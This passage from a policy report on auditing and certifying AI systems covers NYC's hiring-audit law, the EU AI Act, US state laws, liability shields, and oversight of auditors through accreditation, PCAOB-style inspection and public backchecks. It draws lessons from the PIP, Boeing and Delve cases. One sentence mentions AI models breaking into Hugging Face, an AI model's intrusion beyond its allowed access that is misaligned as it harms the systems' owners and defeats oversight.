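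The city also left much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors largely decide for themselves how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this. When the audit firm Eticas tried to automate the required tests, it ran into further problems, including unreliable data and the choice of demographic groups, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025).

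Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13. Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find these documents or benefit from them.

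The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way they use it. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider can't tell whether they do or whether they never open an application with a low score. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA.

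Employers also had good reason to use that discretion. Publishing a poor impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Each day of use can count as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost more than $500,000 if the city found them.

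New York City rarely enforced its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's press release, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble spotting violations, especially when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

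*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, gives some of the state Comptroller's figures. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The department had received only two complaints, which is unsurprising because many applicants don't know that software is screening them. When the auditors called the city 12 times to complain, only three calls reached the right place.

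Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections will help, but the city would still have to guess which employers to inspect. It could instead require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. Filing neither would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could check a random sample of the statements.

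### Which systems need an outside check in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties than New York City's law, but it lets the makers of most high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. A notified body, a private organisation designated by an EU country, assesses the rest. The dates below are the ones the EU set when it postponed the rules in 2026.

| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
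|---|---|---|---|
| AI in products that already need an outside check | Software that looks for tumours in scans | Usually a notified body, as part of the product's normal assessment | August 2028 |
| Biometric systems | Software that identifies people by their faces | The maker, if it fully follows officially recognised standards, and otherwise a notified body | December 2027 |
| Other listed uses | Software for hiring, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan | The maker | December 2027 |

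The same hiring software can therefore need an outside audit in New York City but not in Paris. The European self-assessment is much broader, though. The maker must check the system's data quality, accuracy and security, and whether people can properly oversee it, then sign a declaration that it complies with the law. If the declaration is wrong, the maker risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (smaller companies face lower limits). National authorities can also order the system off the market.

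The EU relies mainly on penalties afterwards rather than outside checks beforehand. This is reasonable for thousands of ordinary business tools, because notified bodies could hardly examine them all. But it works only if the authorities inspect some of those tools, and New York City's experience is not encouraging.

The AI Act limits the discretion that weakened Local Law 144. A maker can conclude that its system isn't high-risk despite falling under a listed use, for instance because the system only does a narrow clerical task. But the maker must document its reasons, and it can't use this exemption if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. Most software that ranks job applicants probably profiles them.

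Makers of biometric systems can't choose self-assessment until officially recognised standards cover the relevant requirements, so delays by the standards committees mean more work for notified bodies.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a product. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

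A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The makers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to search.

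The second exception is understandable because qualified evaluators are scarce. But a reluctant company could also use it by offering so little money or access that nobody suitable applies. The code does require a company that relies on the exception to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. When an outside evaluation does go ahead, it mainly tests the model rather than auditing how the company makes decisions.

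OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing carries no penalty, but Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue. The maximum is the same for breaking the rules, so a developer with a dangerous model can't lower its maximum fine by refusing access. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

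That comes close to a ban on release, although a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know how willing the Commission will be to use them against a popular product.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York both regulate the largest AI developers, but neither state requires them to hire an outside auditor. SB 53, a California law from 2025, requires these developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe how they use outsiders to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently report that it used no outside evaluators and still comply.

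New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach after amendments in 2026. An earlier version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York dropped that ban, the strongest consequence on the list, along with its requirement for outside audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use of outside assessors | Optional, with similar disclosures | Compulsory from January 2028 |
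| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 |

Penalties in California and New York still give voluntary audits some legal force. If a developer promises a yearly outside audit in its published plan and skips one, California's attorney general can sue. Developers can avoid this risk by promising less, so the law is better at keeping them honest about their outside checks than at getting them to arrange any.

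California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Two years after the veto, the companies' own promises under the White House Accord go further on outside audits than California's law does.

### Should certified companies get protection from lawsuits?

A government can reward companies that pass an audit instead of punishing those that refuse one. The first version of California's SB 813, the bill on independent verification organizations, would have let a developer use certification by one of these organizations as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

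Greater legal certainty could be a powerful incentive for developers to join a certification scheme, even one with demanding audits. Developers don't know how courts will treat harm caused by AI, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The public would also benefit if audits made developers fix problems before anyone got hurt.

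The danger is that the certificate is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI product has a 5% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and that a $2 million fix would cut the chance to 1%. If the developer has to pay for any harm, the fix reduces its expected damages by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million. That is more than the fix costs, so the developer makes it.

Suppose a certificate gives the developer complete protection from liability, and the certifier misses the problem 20% of the time. The developer can apply without making the fix. If the certifier catches the problem, the developer pays the $2 million to fix it and applies again. If not, it pays nothing for the fix and has no liability. This lowers its average spending on the fix from $2 million to $1.6 million, so it saves money unless the second application costs more than $500,000. A developer that would have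 fixed the product without the protection now has a reason to wait and see whether the certifier catches the problem.

Partial protection does less damage. A developer that expects to get the certificate either way will still make the fix if

(1 − s) × R > C

Here s is the share of damages that the certificate removes, R is how much the fix reduces expected damages, and C is what the fix costs. With R at $4 million and C at $2 million, the certificate can remove any share below half without changing the developer's decision. A government won't know these figures in practice, but the formula shows that complete protection is the worst choice, because it leaves the developer with no financial reason to do anything the certifier doesn't check.

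Official approval can also prevent victims from suing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that a man injured when a catheter burst during heart treatment couldn't sue the maker under state law for a faulty design, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of that kind. It would be much harder to justify the same protection for a company that had passed a few weeks of tests by an auditor it had chosen and paid.

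Supporters of liability protection can reply that lawsuits are a weak deterrent, because it can be hard to prove that a chatbot caused an injury and no developer could pay for the worst disasters. These are good reasons to add audits to liability but poor reasons to replace it. Lawsuits also bring out internal documents, as Epic's case against Apple did, and these can show regulators and the public what an auditor missed.

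A weaker reward for certification could still attract companies. A court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let the victim prove otherwise. Or the certificate could protect the developer only from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In either case, the developer should lose the protection if it hid evidence from the auditor, knew about the problem, or changed the system after the audit.

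Under the EU's new product liability rules, a company that has passed its assessment under the AI Act may still have to compensate people its product injures. The rules explicitly cover software and AI, and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

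## Who oversees the auditors

A fine or sales ban based on a faulty audit is unsound, so someone has to check the auditors. Through accreditation, a recognised body decides in advance whether a certifier is fit to work. An overseer can also inspect finished audits for mistakes. AI certifiers can now get accreditation, but hardly anyone inspects their finished audits.

### From the certificate up to the government

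Suppose a British insurer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages its claims chatbot. It pays a private certifier for an audit. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits the certifier, and the government appoints UKAS. Accreditation bodies from other countries also evaluate UKAS through a European association.

Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), UKAS, which sits at the top of this chain, must operate as a nonprofit and is the only body the government recognises for accrediting British certifiers. Its income comes mainly from fees paid by the bodies it accredits, so the assessed party pays at this level too. This is less dangerous than it is for auditors, because UKAS's monopoly prevents an unhappy certifier from switching to a more lenient British accreditor.

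The government holds quarterly meetings with UKAS and can commission an independent review of it. It expects UKAS to report on matters such as complaints, appeals, serious lapses at accredited bodies and "customer satisfaction data". Those customers are mostly the bodies that UKAS is supposed to police. In the memorandum, the government doesn't ask UKAS to estimate how many certificates went to companies that didn't deserve them.

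Accreditation bodies in different countries recognise each other's work. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over this arrangement from two older organisations in January 2026. Mutual recognition spares companies from repeating the same audit in every market, but a careless accreditor in one country can devalue certificates elsewhere.

UKAS began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 with a pilot, with seven certifiers in the first group and twelve in the second. It watched their auditors at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first to gain accreditation. BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November 2025, along with an accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body, though the date usually given is January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026)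 appeared.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, convened the British experts who helped write the rules for AI certifiers. It also sells copies of those rules and certifies companies. When the rules came out, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and pointed out that many of the firms selling AI assurance in Britain also develop AI. The warning is reasonable, but BSI stands to gain if customers insist on accredited certifiers.

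### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of a certifier

Those rules are ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ANAB, the American accreditation body, requires both (*ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*). NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces many of the clauses in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

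Under the independence rules, a certifier may not sell its clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits either, even under another name. People who have advised a client on its management system should normally wait two years before auditing it. These rules would have prohibited the mix of auditing and consulting that Arthur Andersen sold to Enron.

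The rules on competence are more modest. Each auditor needs:

- a university education or equivalent training;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection;
- at least one year of work related to AI;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to ten days or three audits.

The team as a whole must also understand the kind of AI it is auditing. That requirement is probably enough for auditing an insurer's procedures, but not for testing a frontier model.

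Fixed minimums for experience are easy to verify but crude. An auditor may learn less about AI from four years in data protection than from six months of testing chatbots. The corresponding standard for information security also required four years' experience but dropped the figure in 2024, according to INAB's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client intends to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it can't do the job without this material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. But the certifier makes this decision itself, and it has a financial reason not to insist on access, since doing so delays its fee or loses it the client.

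The certificate must state that it doesn't entitle the client to label its products or services as certified. For example, an insurer may tell customers that its management system is certified, but it may not put a certification seal on its chatbot.

### What accreditation seldom checks

Before accrediting BSI, UKAS assessed its technical ability and management system. An accreditor reads the certifier's procedures, checks its auditors' qualifications and accompanies some of the auditors on an audit. These checks should catch a certifier that employs unqualified people or has no process for handling complaints.

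This oversight is much less likely to reveal whether past verdicts were right. An auditor who knows that UKAS is watching will probably be more careful than usual. To measure accuracy, UKAS would have to choose some of last year's certificates at random, send a second team to the same companies and compare the results, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat. Without such checks, a certifier could keep excellent records while wrongly approving one client in five, and its accreditor might not notice until a customer complained or a scandal broke.

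### How America inspects its financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviews finished audits. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, as a private nonprofit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board, which sets auditing standards. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. It can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration.

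Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and review parts of each, without repeating the whole audit. They mostly pick audits where they think mistakes are likely, plus a few at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They concentrate on difficult areas such as revenue, read the auditors' working papers and question the team.

Firms also shouldn't be able to predict which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It then reviewed and altered its papers for some of those audits. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over this and cheating on internal exams.

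The PCAOB's best-known statistic is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which inspectors find that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct. PCAOB staff put the rate at 46% for audits inspected in 2023 and 39% for those inspected in 2024. At the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%.

The improvement continued in 2025, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the six largest firms also got better results.

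These rates don't represent American audits in general, because inspectors favor audits they expect to have problems. A fall in the rates could mean that auditors have improved, that inspectors chose easier cases, or that inspectors became more lenient. Publishing a separate rate each year for the randomly chosen audits would rule out the second explanation.

Other evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Some countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began,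 as they would if investors trusted the figures more.

China was one of the countries that kept inspectors out. When inspectors gained full access in 2022, they found deficiencies in all four of the audits they examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. Eight audits are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that deficiencies can accumulate when audit firms aren't inspected.

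None of this has made the PCAOB secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The SEC then replaced the board's leadership, cut its budget and roughly halved the chair's pay. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent most of his career at the audit firm EY. In June 2026 he outlined plans to change the inspection programme and a new standard on firms' quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). If results improve under a new inspection method, they could be hard to compare with the old ones.

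### PIP's breast implants

In Europe, private notified bodies decide whether many medical devices may go on sale. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality system. For years PIP filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants.

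TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. Staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The auditors didn't test the implants or go through the purchasing records, which would have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often.

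PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A German patient's case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The German courts rejected her claim, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

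The two outcomes show how much depends on what the rules require an auditor to do. TÜV Rheinland could argue that PIP had deceived it too and that it had followed the procedure. An accreditor that checked only whether it had done so might well have agreed.

The EU now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. National authorities assess the notified bodies jointly with experts from the European Commission and other countries, which makes it harder for one country to protect a lenient body at home. The stricter rules have also led to a shortage of notified bodies. Only about 20 had qualified when the rules took effect in May 2021, and the EU later gave manufacturers several more years to get new certificates.

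For AI, the equivalent of PIP's purchasing records might be a developer's bills for computing power, which could reveal an undeclared training run.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. When they approve a design, they are supposed to act for the government rather than their employer. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

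The aircraft had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far in one go. The later version relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. Boeing didn't make the change clear to important FAA officials, and it persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, both after the sensor gave false readings, killed 346 people.

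Delegation is hard to avoid, since no agency could employ enough engineers to check every part of a modern airliner. But the FAA no longer understood how the parts worked together. Its staff could review the documents Boeing sent, but they depended on Boeing to tell them which changes mattered. An engineer who believed the software was weak and rarely active had no reason to ask what would happen if its sensor failed.

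In Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Congressional investigators published the figure in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA could have run a similar survey itself, and an overseer of AI auditors could do so every year at little cost.

Congress reacted in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and by prohibiting companies from interfering with them. The FAA still delegates work to companies, though. It took over the final check of each new 737 MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these checks again.

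An overseer that read only AI auditors' final reports could end up in the FAA's position. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on Anthropic's own measurements of its unreleased models, so a regulator that relied on METR's summary would be two steps away from the evidence.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies get security certifications, including SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy, under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Business customers often ask for this report before trusting a supplier with their data.

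In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer accused Delve of selling fake compliance. According to this account, Delve supplied invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. The writer also alleged that nearly all of Delve's clients used two audit firms that simply approved what Delve gave them.

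Delve denied this. It said that it only provides software, that independent licensed auditors write the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that the evidence the author called invented was templates of the kind its competitors also offer.

What happened after the allegations is easier to establish than the allegations themselves. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, had obtained two certifications through Delve and announced that it would redo them with another provider. LiteLLM had also just suffered an attack that put malicious code into its product. The attack doesn't show that LiteLLM's certifications were false, because a company with good controls can still be hacked.

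Even Delve's own account of its business shows a weakness in the system. A company that prepares the evidence and also introduces clients to auditors can send more work to the auditors who cause the fewest delays. The client may never notice, because it also wants the report quickly.

The AICPA can respond to poor work through its standards and peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work, normally every three years. Only state boards can take away an accountant's licence. Peer review is closer to a backcheck than accreditation is, but the reviewed firm usually chooses and pays its reviewer, and three years is a long interval in a business that promises certification within weeks.

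The AICPA is moving further into AI. Desai describes its joint offering with the company AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The tests would make it harder to pass with paperwork alone, but they would not settle who checks the testers.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a body like the PCAOB for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the civil service and adapt faster, but government would have the final say over its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, publish analyses of the market, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations.

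They suggest the body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would go further than the PCAOB, whose inspectors mainly review the first auditor's working papers. It needn't be expensive. If ten developers each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating two of those audits in full would add about $2 million.

With so few audits, however, rechecking a few findings from each would be better than repeating one or two in full. Suppose an auditor gets 10% of its findings wrong and its errors are independent. A recheck of four findings has a 34% chance of including at least one error, while a recheck of 20 has an 88% chance. The auditor shouldn't know in advance which findings the overseer will choose.

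To recheck an audit, a second auditor needs evidence from the time of the original. If the developer has deleted the model version or the test logs, the second auditor can't tell whether the first was wrong or the system has changed. Germer (2026) makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An AI law could require developers to keep each audited version, and auditors to keep their notes, for several years.

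The White House Accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. It also sets no qualifications for them, so a developer could hire a firm that has no experience with AI.

Audit firms are among those who want to close this gap. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

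Both would profit from such rules, and Schellman was in the first group of certifiers to seek UKAS accreditation for AI management systems. The argument about undercutting is still good, because thorough audits cost more and a developer that only needs to say it has hired an auditor has little reason to pay the difference. A government should take these firms' evidence about bad practice seriously but ask others to write the entry requirements.

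### Could public institutes do the backchecks?

A new overseer would take years to set up, but the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already have staff who test frontier models. Both have worked with leading developers under voluntary agreements, and neither depends on fees from those companies. The two bodies could start by repeating a sample of private auditors' tests.

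Suppose a private auditor reports that a model's filters block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. An institute could test the same version with its own requests. If the filters blocked only 80%, the institute could ask the auditor for an explanation and publish the discrepancy without describing the requests that got through. A few dozen such checks would give buyers and regulators a record of how often each auditor was right, which accreditation doesn't provide.

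The institutes are better suited to repeating tests, which is similar to the work they already do, than to deciding whether an auditor understood a company's safety culture. That would require interviews and internal records, and the institutes have no general power to demand either. An institute that helped a developer strengthen a filter before release also shouldn't check an audit of that filter.

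Access is the bigger problem, because a developer that works with an institute voluntarily can stop if the results become embarrassing. Governments could solve this by making backchecks a condition of selling AI to public bodies. The companies in the White House Accord could also include backchecks in the minimum standards they have promised for January 2027. They would have little to lose if they trust their auditors.

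Governments have their own stake in the results, so institutes from two countries could check the same sample of findings. That would make it harder for either one to hide a bad result or invent one.

### Expertise, capture and too few firms

A government that can't find enough experts to examine AI companies may also struggle to find enough to examine their auditors, although that job is smaller. An overseer can hire one auditor to repeat another's work and needs its own experts mainly when the two disagree. It still needs some, however. The FAA delegated so much that its own engineers missed the most important change to the aircraft, and an AI overseer that never tested a model itself would probably lose its skills in the same way. Higher pay would help with recruitment, though politicians can reverse it, as the cut at the PCAOB shows.

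Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent. The people who know most about auditing have usually worked for audit firms, and many hope to return. KPMG exploited this when it recruited PCAOB staff who brought inspection lists with them. Brundage and colleagues recommend clear rules on conflicts of interest, funding from several sources, and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They would also let several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government could control the board. This could also make the board harder to abolish, but governments that disagree about AI might leave seats empty for years.

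Strict oversight can also entrench large firms. After Congress created the PCAOB, more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies, according to the accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox. The firms that left seem to have done worse work than those that stayed, so their exit was partly a benefit. Size may also improve quality. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB*, reports that deficiency rates in audits of brokers and dealers fell in 2025, particularly among auditors that do many such audits.

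Such a loss would do more harm in AI, because much of the expertise is in small organisations. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. A similar rule for audits of frontier developers could exclude almost everyone except the big accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still take part in limited roles, and academics could train to do audits alongside their research.

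Brundage and colleagues also worry that small auditors will refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits, and suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice in good faith. They accept that this protection mustn't create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. PIP is a reason for caution, because once the manufacturer was bankrupt, its victims had few others to sue. A narrower rule could protect auditors from lawsuits by the developers they criticise, while still letting injured users sue a negligent auditor.

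Auditors are also harder to punish when there are only a few of them. If a regulator closes one of three qualified firms, developers have fewer auditors to choose from and the other two can raise their prices, so auditors who know this have less to fear. Regulators therefore need penalties that hurt a firm without destroying it. In 2004 an SEC judge barred EY, then called Ernst & Young, from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because of its business ties with a client. A similar ban would cost an AI auditor money and damage its reputation, but the developers it already audits could keep using it.
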